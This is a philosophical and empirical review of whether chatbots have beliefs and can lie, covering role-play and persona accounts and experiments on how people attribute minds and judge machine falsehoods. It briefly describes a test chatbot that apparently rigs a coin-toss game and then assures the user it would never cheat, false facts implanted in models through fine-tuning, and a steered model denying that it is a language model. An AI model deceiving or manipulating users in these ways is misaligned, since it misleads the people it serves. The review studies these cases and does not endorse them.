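*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) treats a chatbot as a performer. The model is given text that begins like a script, with a description of a helpful assistant, and continues it with what such a character would say. A person may say something false in good faith, to deceive, or out of a habit of making things up. Shanahan and colleagues think only the last of these applies directly to the chatbot. In their view, the character it plays can be mistaken or deceitful, but the network has no beliefs of its own and no "true authentic voice".

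One of their examples is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. The model names France as the champions. They describe this as a simulation of a knowledgeable person speaking from the standpoint of 2018, although it looks like an honest error.

They also doubt that there is one definite character. In a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives consistent answers and finally names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object. A person who had really chosen an object at the start could not do this. Similarly, the text so far is compatible with many characters, and sampling narrows them down as the conversation goes on.

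Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, which have not been fine-tuned to favour one character, and they noted that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. Many models can now do this in their reasoning traces. The rhyming experiment also found "rabbit" active in the network before the model wrote the line ending in that word, so a model can commit to a word to some degree without first writing it down.

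The comparison with the stage fails in a way that matters for honesty. An actor's lines are not assertions because the audience knows that he is acting, but the customer with the lamp hasn't agreed to treat the assistant's statements as a performance. If she spends money because the assistant promised a refund, it does little to help her that the promise came from a character. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots that can send email. Once role play has real effects, the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who acts for itself begins to look moot.

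### "Just" a predictor

Many people who dismiss machine belief make none of these arguments and say only that the system is just a next-token predictor. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) call this "justaism" in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, borrowing the label from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. They complain that people who say "just" rarely specify which capacity the system lacks.

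Critics of this argument compare training to evolution. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, so one could call human beings "just next-child producers", but we don't conclude from this that humans can't think. A simple objective can produce a complicated system, because pursuing it well may require skills that aren't part of the objective. For instance, a model that predicts what people write would do better if it represented what the writers were trying to achieve.

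Hussain and colleagues admit that the analogy is imperfect, since our ancestors' environment may have been richer than text from the internet. The analogy also gives no reason to expect a mind from a simple objective, only a reason not to rule one out. The same evolutionary objective produced oak trees, which few people credit with beliefs. To find out whether a process has produced a mind, one has to examine what it produced.

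They also point out that, because of fine-tuning, the claim that models are "only trained to predict the next token" is now often false. Shanahan had anticipated this, and in his view fine-tuning only changes the question from which words are likely to which likely words human raters would approve of.

### Where debunking arguments fail

*Deflating Deflationism*, by the philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), examines these arguments most carefully. It argues that anyone who says prediction makes belief unnecessary as an explanation has to show that the two explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that prediction is the better one.

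Critics of this argument doubt that explaining a model's output as next-word prediction competes with explaining it by the model's beliefs. We can explain why someone picked up an umbrella by describing her neurons or by saying that she thought it would rain, and most people accept both explanations. Anyone who claims that a machine has no beliefs because it can be described as matrix multiplication must explain why people still have beliefs when they can be described as neurons. Training a model to predict the next token doesn't rule out reasoning either, because prediction covers many different tasks, including the arithmetic of completing "2 + 2 =" correctly.

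Grzankowski and colleagues also question whether prediction is the better explanation. It is simpler, but it fits any output, so it doesn't help anyone forecast what the system will do. "It predicted the next token" would explain a "No" about the lamp as well as it explains the chatbot's "Yes". If we instead say that the chatbot has registered the lamp as a full-price item, we can expect it to offer a refund when the customer rephrases the question too.

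This comparison is slightly unfair because one explanation is vague and the other is specific. A deflationist could offer an equally testable explanation that doesn't mention beliefs, such as that the chatbot says "Yes" to any polite request. Grzankowski and colleagues come close to granting this when they distinguish the claim that a model predicts tokens from the claim that it relies on superficial pattern matching. The dispute is then about which mechanism the network has learned, and experiments can help resolve it.

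Other debunkers argue that a machine lacks something every mind must have, such as a body or a history of sharing thoughts with others. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that it is usually disputed whether a mind needs the feature in question, and hard to prove that machines lack it. For example, fine-tuning on human ratings may well lead a network to represent what people want. That possibility isn't evidence that the network does so, but it means the debunker can't assume that it doesn't.

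They defend what they call modest inflationism. Some mental states, such as conscious experience, plausibly require a great deal of a system, while others require less. On an account they take from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, believing something means having an internal state with that content that plays the usual causal role of a belief. They claim that a model that met these conditions would have a real, if minimal, kind of mental state, though they don't claim that the account is the whole truth about human belief. Their working hypothesis is that language models sometimes meet the conditions.

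The weakest part of their case is its appeal to the fact that so many people already talk to chatbots as if they had minds. They count this as evidence, though they accept that further facts could defeat it. Companies design chatbots to seem human, so people would probably talk this way whether or not the systems had beliefs. Users talked this way to ELIZA, a very simple chatbot of the 1960s.

### Shevlin's three frameworks

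Henry Shevlin, one of the four philosophers, has since sorted the positions by two questions: whether language models have mental states, and whether users may speak as if the models did. This table follows his *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), except for the last column, which applies each framework to the lamp.

| Framework | Does the chatbot have beliefs? | May users speak as if it did? | The false "Yes" |
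|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless machine | No | No | A faulty output |
| Mere role-player | No | Yes, as they do about fiction | A mistake or a lie by a character |
| Minimal cognitive agent | Perhaps, in a limited and graded sense | Yes, and sometimes literally | Possibly the system's own error or lie |

Shevlin challenges the view of chatbots as mindless machines with the neuroscientist David Marr's point that an information-processing system can be described by its purpose, its procedure and its physical workings, and that these descriptions complement one another. He does think the workings matter for some mental states. People who report no mental imagery can still solve puzzles about rotating objects, and we say they manage without imagery, not that they have a different kind. Pain and nausea also seem tied to particular mechanisms. Belief and desire depend more on broad patterns of behaviour,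 which makes them better candidates for mental states a machine could have.

Shevlin objects that the role-play view needs somebody to play the role. An improvising actor's character sounds angry because the actor really intends to portray anger. If a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions at all, it is puzzling that we can predict its behaviour so well by treating it as a character. One possible explanation is that the chatbot stitches together patterns from human writing. Shevlin finds this plausible for base models, which drift from voice to voice, but less so for fine-tuned assistants that keep to one personality, take in new information and cooperate with other systems.

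Role play does explain some odd statements well. Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending business in its offices, and it once claimed it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A model that has learned from human writing will produce sentences about its clothes, feelings and opinions whether or not it has any. For the same reason, if the shop's chatbot apologises and says it honestly believed the lamp was refundable, the apology is poor evidence that it did.

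### What deflationists can still say

Hussain and colleagues explicitly exempt Bender and Koller from their criticism, because an argument about form and meaning does specify what is missing. So a deflationist can drop the word "just" and still object that a chatbot's words have no grounding in the world. How serious this objection is depends on the topic. A chatbot that has never seen a coconut may be badly placed to have beliefs about coconuts. But whether the lamp qualifies for a refund depends on a written policy and a sales record, and the chatbot may be able to read both. Bender and Koller count bank accounts and computer file systems among the things people communicate about.

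A second reply appeals to the unstable answers that troubled Goldstein and Levinstein. Grzankowski and colleagues compare a model that gives such answers to a student who does well in one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in everyone else's. A tutor would start to suspect that the student had memorised the answers. But they warn that an isolated failure may have another cause. Models have trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as letters. People also make systematic errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many give a number without noticing that it was Noah.

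Each of these excuses is reasonable, but an inflationist who always finds another has stopped testing the claim. Shevlin's better answer is to accept the instability and treat belief as a matter of degree. A person's religious convictions last for years, while her belief about where her glasses are may last an hour. A chatbot's belief-like states might last for one conversation. The customer has only one conversation with the chatbot, so that would be long enough to make a lie possible.

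The last reply concerns the burden of proof. Deflationists can say that people see minds far too easily, so anyone who claims to have found one in a machine should meet a high standard of proof. Hussain and colleagues answer that people are also inclined to think their own minds are special. Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden on the debunker and quote the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who observed that we would never need to see a lifelong pen pal to infer that he had a mind.

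We trust a pen pal's letters partly because we have known of only one way such letters come about. A machine trained on millions of letters is another way, which weakens the evidence from some kinds of output more than others. A model can copy the way people describe pain without having anything like pain, but it can't reliably work out which of a shop's items qualify for a refund without some state that carries the relevant information. So the deflationist's demand for extra proof is reasonable for reports of feelings, but less so for states that a system would need to do its job.

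### From rich representations to sincere belief

The opposite inference, that a network with rich representations believes what it says and means it, is just as hasty. Someone who has read about truth probes and planned rhymes may draw it. Even modest inflationists require more than rich representations, since on the account they borrow from Fodor a state has to play the causal role of a belief as well as have the right content.

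A network may contain a representation that it doesn't use. Suppose the shop has instructed its chatbot to refuse everybody a refund, and the chatbot tells the customer that she can't have one. The answer is true and matches a "no refund" state that a probe finds in the network, so it looks sincere. If researchers removed that state and the answer stayed the same, the answer probably came from the instruction, unless the network held the same information somewhere else. An honest answer has to be caused by the belief it expresses, and a match between the two doesn't show that it was.

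The state may also represent a character's belief rather than the network's own. A novelist keeps track of what a murderer in her book believes to write his dialogue, without believing any of it. A network that predicts text by many authors would likewise benefit from tracking what they believe, without having to believe it. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Marks and colleagues have developed this idea into a "persona selection model", in which a language model constantly infers which persona suits the context. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related account in which pretraining teaches a model many personas and later training selects and refines one, the Assistant, with its own beliefs and goals.

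If that is right, the Assistant's beliefs may be the closest thing the chatbot has to beliefs of its own, but they depend on the Assistant persona staying active. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a human role and asked whether it was a large language model. It said that it was, but that it was also an engineer. When they shifted its activations away from the Assistant persona, it said that it was not a language model. That answer is false, but it could be a lie, a mistake or fiction, depending on whether the network still represented the truth about itself and how it used that information.

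*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* draws on Chalmers's distinction between a model that plays a role and one that has realised it. It also reports that Slocum and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models by fine-tuning. Some of these behaved much like the model's genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic facts about the world remained brittle. Similar tests could help to distinguish a role from a belief, because a role should be easier to drop.

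Finally, the state may vary with the prompt. A new refund policy should change it, but a customer's anger should not, because her tone has no bearing on whether the lamp qualifies for a refund. A probe reading from a single conversation can't show which of the two affects the state, so researchers would have to vary the policy and the customer's tone separately.

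## What explanations of the mechanism do to people's attributions

Philosophers argue over whether next-word prediction rules out belief, but other people may not connect the two. If they do, learning that a chatbot produces text by predicting words should make them less willing to say that it knows, believes or intends anything. Psychologists call such judgements attributions. As with metaphors and trust, a survey can't show whether people's picture of the mechanism shapes their attributions or the reverse, so researchers have to randomly assign the explanations people receive.

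### Three videos

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, ran the most direct test. In November 2024 they recruited 470 American adults who did not work in computing and who rated their own knowledge of AI as basic at best. One group watched no video. The other three each watched a video of less than five minutes, with the same narrator, a similar opening and a similar passage on how language models learn from large amounts of text. The main part of each video followed one of Dennett's three stances:

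- The machine video took the physical stance and explained next-word prediction. The narrator went through attention, word probabilities and sampling for the phrase "My favorite summer activity is going to the", which a model might complete with "beach" or "mountains".
- The tool video took the design stance. It listed tasks that language models are good for and gave tips on using them.
- The companion video took the intentional stance. The narrator compared talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and called the models "social and intelligent beings".

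Everyone then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from doing computations to holding beliefs and getting hungry, on a scale from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). The companion group's ratings averaged 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups combined. The companion video had mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the group also rated the other 35 higher, so they were not just repeating what they had heard. The machine video did not measurably lower the ratings.

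Chen, Kim and colleagues' *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (2025), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the averages for each group. It sorts the capacities into three categories, "mind", "heart" and "body", taken from older work on how people think about humans, animals and robots.

| Group | All 40 capacities | Mind (includes "knowing things") | Heart (includes "holding beliefs") | Body (includes "having intentions") |
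|---|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 2.89 | 4.58 | 2.48 | 1.63 |
| Machine | 2.80 | 4.54 | 2.40 | 1.46 |
| Tool | 2.90 | 4.55 | 2.58 | 1.57 |
| Companion | 3.37 | 5.05 | 3.05 | 2.00 |

The companion group's overall average is 3.37 here and 2.76 in the later paper, although the ratings are the same. In both papers the overall average is the mean of three category averages, but the later paper sorts the capacities into different categories.

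The machine group's ratings are slightly lower than the no-video group's in every category, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Judging by the standard errors that Chen and colleagues report, the machine video's true effect on the overall average could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.28 to a rise of about 0.10. The video may therefore have lowered ratings modestly, but probably not by as much as the 0.48 by which the companion video raised them.

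The machine video hardly affected what people thought language models were capable of, but it did change other answers. People who had seen it felt more positive about language models than people who had seen no video (4.98 against 4.48 on a 7-point scale) and were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70).

### Knowing without believing

In the later paper, Chen and colleagues derived the categories from the participants' own ratings using factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together from one person to the next. If people who rate "feeling happy" unusually high also tend to rate "holding beliefs" unusually high, the two items go in one category, even if their average ratings differ.

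This produced three categories, which the researchers labelled cognitive (average rating 4.60), emotional (1.75) and physiological (1.12). The cognitive category included "knowing things", remembering things and doing computations. "Holding beliefs" and "having intentions" were in the emotional category.

Chen and colleagues plot the ratings for individual capacities but don't give the exact values. The closest values they report are averages for two groups of five capacities each, covering the ten that they used again in a second study. Reasoning, doing computations, knowing, remembering and having intelligence averaged 5.58. Free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness averaged 2.14, which is somewhat above the average for the emotional category as a whole but still close to the bottom of the scale.

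The categories are loose, since the three factors account for only about 46 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and "emotional" is the researchers' label for a mixed group. But the split between knowing and believing appears in both papers, despite their different ways of forming categories.

Most philosophers would find this split odd. On the usual view, knowing something involves believing it, so a system that knows the lamp was in the sale must also believe that it was. But the survey did not define "know" or "holding beliefs", and the participants probably understood them differently. In everyday speech, anything that stores information and gives it out on request can "know" things. "Holding beliefs" may have suggested religious or political convictions, which few people expect of a chatbot.

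A low rating for "holding beliefs" is therefore weak evidence that people deny chatbots anything like a belief. Many might accept that a chatbot can register that a lamp is not refundable, and they might call this knowing. This is the kind of state that matters for honesty, and researchers who ask only about beliefs could miss that people attribute it to chatbots.

### Nine months later, with answers to check

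In August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the 40 capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the researchers found no sign that the effects of the videos had changed.

The average for the five cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 in the first study to 5.22 in the second, while the average for the five emotional ones hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). Chen and colleagues suggest that people had become more familiar with the technology. But they excluded people who said they knew a lot about AI from the first study and people who used chatbots often from the second, so the two samples may not be comparable.

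The second study also tested whether the videos affected how people use a chatbot's answers. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious chatbot called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies. Half gave the right answer and half the wrong one, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. For instance, one reply first said that food takes about 7 seconds and later said that it stays in the oesophagus for around 30.

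The video made no clear difference to how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was 74 to 77 per cent of the time in every group. But contradictions reduced agreement more in the machine group. Across all groups, people agreed with 85 per cent of the consistent replies and 62 per cent of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 87 and 57 per cent in the machine group.

Chen and colleagues think that presenting language models as machines may make people more vigilant. This seems reasonable, since someone just told that a model picks one likely word after another has a reason to check whether the words fit together. Such vigilance did not necessarily make participants' answers more accurate, because a self-contradictory reply was as likely as a consistent one to start with the right answer, and participants were right about 45 per cent of the time with either. Still, the result suggests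 that explaining the mechanism can affect how people treat a chatbot's statements without much affecting what they think is behind them.

Some participants rated the ten capacities only after working with Theta. Among those who had seen the companion video, their average cognitive rating was 5.41, compared with 5.83 for people who had not done the task first. In the tool group, the averages were 4.79 and 5.33. The emotional ratings did not differ reliably. These comparisons were exploratory, and there was no clear difference across the whole sample. But they make sense if people judge what a system knows by the quality of its answers and judge whether it has beliefs in some other way.

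### Wording in news stories and product descriptions

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster, reports an experiment with 529 participants. Some read a news story that used human-like metaphors for language models, and others read a version with computational metaphors. The wording had no effect on the mental capacities they attributed to the models. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for thought above that of infants, animals and robots, but not above that of adults. They rated its capacity for experience below that of everything else they rated except robots.

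The abstract gives no averages or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how small an effect the study could have detected. The result also looks inconsistent with the companion video's effect, since participants in both cases saw a model described in human terms. How much each description claimed may explain the difference. Readers can easily overlook a journalist's metaphor, whereas the video's narrator told viewers directly that the models understand people and show empathy.

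Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, looked at trust instead. They showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, worded either in human terms or without them. Overall, the human wording did not make people more likely to trust a product. The combination of product type and kind of human wording seemed to matter more. Trust is not evidence of what readers thought was happening inside the products, because someone can trust a calculator without imagining that it has a mind. But the result does suggest that replacing a few words in a description has little effect by itself.

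### Consciousness, and what familiarity does to it

Several surveys cover consciousness rather than belief, but they still show how people's views vary with their use of chatbots.

Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 American adults for a study published in 2024, and two-thirds of the adults thought that ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?*, a Polish follow-up, found the same belief among 74 per cent of 1,736 people. Colombatto said of the American results that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality".

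Saying that most people think ChatGPT is conscious overstates what these surveys found. Participants gave a rating from 1 to 100, and anything above 1 counted as attributing some consciousness. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale with 410 Americans, and 57 per cent chose a number above 1. But the median was 6, so at least half of the participants rated ChatGPT 6 or lower. Many of those who chose a low number above 1 may have meant only that they couldn't rule consciousness out.

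In the 2024 study, the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. One would expect the opposite if using a chatbot taught people that it only predicts words, and if that made them doubt that it has a mind. But using a chatbot may not teach people much about the mechanism, since regular users in the Searchlight poll were as likely as everyone else to say that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

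Colombatto and colleagues did not find the same pattern in 2025. How often people used chatbots such as ChatGPT was unrelated to their consciousness ratings, but people who often used companion apps such as Replika gave higher ones. Companion apps may encourage belief in machine minds, but people who already find such minds plausible may also be more likely to use them.

The Polish study suggests that people attribute consciousness to ChatGPT partly because they don't understand how it works, and it recommends better education. More educated participants were slightly more sceptical, but this is only weak evidence for that explanation. The machine video comes closer to testing it, because it gave viewers some of the missing understanding. "Being conscious" was one of the 40 capacities on Chen and colleagues' list, and the average for its category was only slightly lower in the machine group.

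### Which attributions go with trust

Colombatto and colleagues also examined whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT are more willing to take its advice. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had taken the test earlier, so it was right only about 62 per cent of the time. Participants switched 58 per cent of the time when the advice conflicted with their first answer.

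Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental states, half related to intelligence and half to experience. The intelligence items again included "knowing", but belief was not on the list. The average ratings were 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants who gave higher intelligence ratings took ChatGPT's advice more often, while those who gave higher experience ratings took it slightly less often. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' second study, cognitive ratings predicted agreement with Theta but emotional ratings did not.

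The researchers found no sign that people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious followed its advice more. They calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, and the data were about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. This is evidence against a positive correlation, which is stronger than a failure to find one. Chen and colleagues do not have this kind of evidence for the machine video.

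Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, but this stated trust did not match their behaviour. A questionnaire on trust can therefore give a misleading idea of what people will do.

These correlations suggest that someone's confidence in a chatbot's answer about a refund depends more on whether they think it knows the policy than on whether they think it has feelings or an inner life. Because they are only correlations, they don't show that raising someone's opinion of ChatGPT's intelligence would make them follow its advice.

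### Why the machine video changed so little

One simple explanation is that the ratings had little room to fall. In the three groups that did not see the companion video, the emotional capacities averaged 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1. Even if the machine video had convinced every viewer that language models have no beliefs, intentions or feelings, the average could not have dropped by much more than half a point. Some people may have given low ratings because they already assumed that a computer has no beliefs, however they thought it worked.

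This can't explain the result for cognitive capacities, whose ratings averaged 4.47 in the same groups and could have fallen by more than three points. Perhaps the participants saw no conflict between predicting words and knowing things, because knowing something about summer helps to predict "beach" after a phrase about summer. If so, they reasoned much like the philosophers who say that prediction and belief are not rival explanations.

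A second possibility is that a chatbot's behaviour influences people more than any description of it. As *LLMorphism* (2026) points out, for most of history almost nothing but humans could produce open-ended, meaningful language, so people plausibly assume there is a mind behind a fluent and relevant reply. Colombatto and colleagues cite a study in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute more mental capacities to it.

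The style of a model's answers also affects how conscious it seems. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which signs of self-reflection and emotion in a dialogue did more than apparent knowledge to make a model seem conscious. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives the example of a model that writes "I might be wrong". In the survey, the same cue made some people attribute more consciousness and others less. If a lecture on word prediction has similarly mixed effects, they could cancel out in a group average.

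*The Embodied Hijack* cites research in which people still saw a mind in a system after researchers told them it was artificial. But telling people that a system is artificial doesn't explain how it works, so this research supports the second explanation only indirectly.

Behaviour can't be the whole explanation either, because descriptions can also affect people's ratings. The companion video changed ratings without giving people any new experience of a chatbot. Many participants in the first study also had little experience of how ChatGPT behaves, since about 14 per cent had never used it and another 47 per cent had used it only a few times.

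The five-minute videos may also have been too short to change ideas about computers and minds that people form over many years. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the immediate effect of a single message. But the companion video was no longer than the machine video, so length doesn't explain why only the companion video worked.

The narration seems a better explanation. In the companion video, the narrator stated the conclusion that the models understand people. In the machine video, the narrator said that models "simply predict what word comes next" but never said that they therefore have no beliefs. Viewers had to make that inference themselves, and it is the disputed step in the deflationist's argument.

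The machine video also used some words that a deflationist would avoid. The narrator called one stage "context understanding" and said that attention helps the model "pay attention" to clues. The narrator also invited viewers to think about how they would complete the phrase about summer, then said that attention in language models works similarly. A viewer could reasonably have concluded that the model does something rather like what people do. The video was a fair introduction to next-word prediction but not a strong test of the claim that a chatbot is nothing more than autocomplete.

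### The same kind of explanation applied to people

Mechanistic explanations can have large effects when they are about humans or creatures like them. In *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, Nahmias (2006) asked students to imagine a planet called Erta, whose inhabitants look, talk and behave much as we do. In one version, neuroscientists have discovered that chemical reactions and neurological processes in the brain completely cause everything Ertans do, and that earlier events involving genes and the physical environment completely cause those processes. In the other, psychologists have discovered that thoughts, desires and plans completely cause everything Ertans do, and that genes and upbringing completely cause those.

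| What causes the Ertans' actions | Act of their own free will | Deserve credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| Processes in the brain | 18% (4 of 22) | 19% (4 of 21) |
| Thoughts, desires and plans | 72% (18 of 25) | 77% (17 of 22) |

In both versions, earlier events fully determine what the Ertans do, so determinism alone doesn't explain the difference. Nahmias thinks that the students who read about the brain assumed that the Ertans' thoughts played no part in their actions, which he calls bypassing. He thinks people can accept that someone's choices have causes, as long as the causes work through what the person thinks and wants. He concedes that there are other interpretations. For example, readers of the psychological version might have ignored the determinism and imagined that the Ertans could still choose their own thoughts.

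The experiment was small, and the table leaves out students who failed a check on whether they had understood the story. In the neurological version about a third failed, and 75 per cent of those said that the Ertans had free will. Many of them explained that the Ertans are like us, and that brain chemistry and genes can't account for everything we do. Including the students who failed raises the share who ascribed free will in that version from 18 to about 37 per cent, which is much closer to the figure for the psychological version but still far below it. Their answers also show how people can protect a firm belief in someone's freedom by rejecting the explanation that threatens it.

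Two differences might explain why a mechanistic explanation had a large effect here and almost none in Chen and colleagues' experiment. People normally assume that creatures like us are free and responsible, so the ratings had plenty of room to fall. Nahmias's story also said that brain processes "completely" cause every action, which seems to leave no role for thoughts. The machine video made no such claim about word probabilities.

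The two experiments also measured different things. Nahmias asked about free will and blame, and he did not say in his neurological story that the Ertans have no thoughts or beliefs. The students may have assumed that the Ertans had thoughts and beliefs but that these had no influence. Similarly, someone might accept that a chatbot's network represents the refund policy and still think that word statistics alone produced its answer. That person would consider the representation irrelevant to whether the answer was honest.

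### An explanation that includes internal states

No participant in these experiments was told about internal representations or asked whether a system believed a particular statement. The machine video covered only attention, probabilities and sampling. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence of what people would conclude if they learned about the Othello network's internal board or the swap of "spider" for "ant".

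A suitable experiment could build on Chen and colleagues' design and Nahmias's. One group would hear only that the shop's chatbot predicts words. Another would also hear that the chatbot represented the lamp as non-refundable while predicting them, and that this representation normally guides its answers. The researchers would then ask both groups whether the chatbot "knew" that the lamp was not refundable, "took this to be true" and "believed" it. Asking all three questions would avoid relying on "believed" alone, which people may reserve for convictions.

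A third group should hear that the chatbot had the same representation but that it never affected the chatbot's answers. People who care about what a state does should be less willing to attribute a belief to this chatbot. If participants are just as willing, the mere mention of something inside the machine was probably enough to persuade them.

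## How people judge a false statement by a machine

In the experiments with videos and news stories, participants judged what language models are capable of in general. The customer with the lamp only has to decide what to call one false sentence. In several studies, people made this kind of judgement, first about robots and later about chatbots. In some of them, people were much more willing to say the machine lied than their low ratings of machine belief would suggest.

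### A receptionist called Ken

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) gave people a short story about a hotel receptionist called Ken, who is an experienced employee in some versions and, in others, "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence" that can make its own decisions. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but he replies that she is not in the hotel.

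The story has two endings. In one, Mary is in her office, so Ken's statement is false. In the other, she has gone out on errands without Ken's knowledge, so his statement happens to be true, like the Sartre prisoner's statement about the cemetery.

Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each one of the four versions. He analysed the answers of 333, leaving out those who failed an attention or comprehension check, rushed the main task or were not native English speakers. Participants said whether Ken had lied, whether he had intended to deceive the guest and whether he had actually deceived the guest. They also rated how much blame he deserved, from 1 to 7.

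| Ken | His statement | He lied | He intended to deceive | He did deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | False | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| Robot | False | 92% | 85% | 97% |
| Human | True by accident | 75% | 97% | 16% |
| Robot | True by accident | 64% | 78% | 18% |

Kneer gives the percentages for lying in his text. The last two columns are calculated from his regression coefficients, which determine the percentage in each group.

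When the statement was false, people judged Ken almost the same way whether he was a robot or a human. They also blamed the robot about as much as the human, whether the statement turned out to be true or false, though they blamed both less when it was true.

Kneer concludes that, in this setting, the ordinary concept of lying applies to machines "in just the same way" as to people. This conclusion is a little too strong for the accidentally true statements, where participants were clearly less willing to say that the robot intended to deceive than that a person did. The gap of 11 percentage points in judgements of lying was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read that ending, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of this size.

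A more important limitation is that readers learn from the story what the robot thinks. They didn't have to decide whether a machine could have a view about where Mary was, because they read in the second paragraph that it had one and then stated the opposite. Kneer defends this by arguing that a machine can clearly hold information and could also represent some of it as true or false, even if one would rather not call that believing. He may be right, but his experiment shows how people judge a machine once they have been told its state of mind, and the customer with the lamp is not told that.

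### A hotel inside a volcano

*Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (Banks, 2025) did not specify the machine's state of mind. Banks interviewed 28 non-experts and showed them screenshots of invented conversations with ChatGPT, including one meant to illustrate dishonesty. In it, a user asks for help planning a holiday in Hawaii, and the chatbot suggests a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a rare species of flying dog.

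Fifteen of the 28 called this bad behaviour. Four called it good, because they hadn't noticed that the suggestions were untrue and thought the chatbot was creative and helpful. The other nine had mixed views. Some found the conversation funny, or harmless because the user seemed to realise the chatbot was making things up.

Few people described the Hawaii answers as lies. Banks counted 19 remarks that treated them as untrue but unintended, and classed these as "hallucination". Only 7 remarks suggested deception, such as by calling the answers lies or saying that the chatbot failed to admit a falsehood it knew about. One participant reasoned from the picture of AI as a next-word predictor, saying that it is good at "predicting what text message fits best based on patterns, rather than verifying facts".

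Eleven participants made the remarks about hallucination, and five of them also made all the remarks about deception. One of those five was the participant who explained next-word prediction. So people can describe the same answer both as an unintended error and in the language of deceit, even when their picture of the machine seems to rule deceit out.

They talked quite differently about another conversation, in which the chatbot proposes a coin-tossing game. If the user wins, she gets another free answer, and if she loses, she donates to a charity for AI welfare. The chatbot wins three times in a row and, when she grows suspicious, assures her that it would never cheat. Twenty people called this bad behaviour. The most common complaint was subterfuge, with 20 remarks about things such as trickery, manipulation and cheating.

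In the coin-tossing game, the chatbot can gain from a false belief, while in the conversation about a flying dog, nobody can. This may be why people saw deceit in the first conversation and error in the second. But the two conversations differ in many other ways, and one researcher sorted all the remarks, so this explanation would need to be tested in an experiment.

Participants also found fault with people, whatever the machine had done. Some thought the user should have known better or should have walked away. Others blamed the programmers. One said that the AI was "looking out for its best interests" and, a moment later, that this was "a problem with the programmer". This participant evidently saw no conflict between saying that the AI had its own interests and holding the programmer responsible for them.

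### Deception that nobody intended

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for cases in which a technology misleads people but has no intent to deceive. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to ChatGPT. This deception arises from the setting in which people use the machine, and designers can arrange that setting so that mental shortcuts mislead users. People generally assume that what they hear is true unless something seems suspicious, and a fluent, friendly chatbot gives them little reason to check.

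In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) emphasise the user's part in deception. When a chatbot shows typing dots or uses sympathetic phrases, users infer the rest from their experience of talking to people. Narwane and colleagues suggest that users who recognise their part could take back some control, but admit that the user's part makes responsibility harder to assign.

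The term stretches the word "deception", which usually implies intent. It is useful for describing how a whole product misleads people about what it is, but less so for a particular falsehood, because a designer can want the shop's chatbot to sound friendly without wanting anyone to believe something false about refunds.

Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States, all of whom had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and reported receiving deceptive answers. Over-simplified answers were the most common kind, reported by 54 per cent of respondents, while 47 per cent reported outdated information and only 16 per cent reported fabricated stories. The researchers chose both the word "deceptive" and the categories, and most people would call an outdated answer a mistake. The survey therefore can't show how many users felt that ChatGPT had deceived them in the ordinary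 sense.

Fifty per cent of respondents held ChatGPT's designers or creators responsible, 21 per cent chose ChatGPT itself and 10 per cent chose users. About 18 per cent gave other answers.

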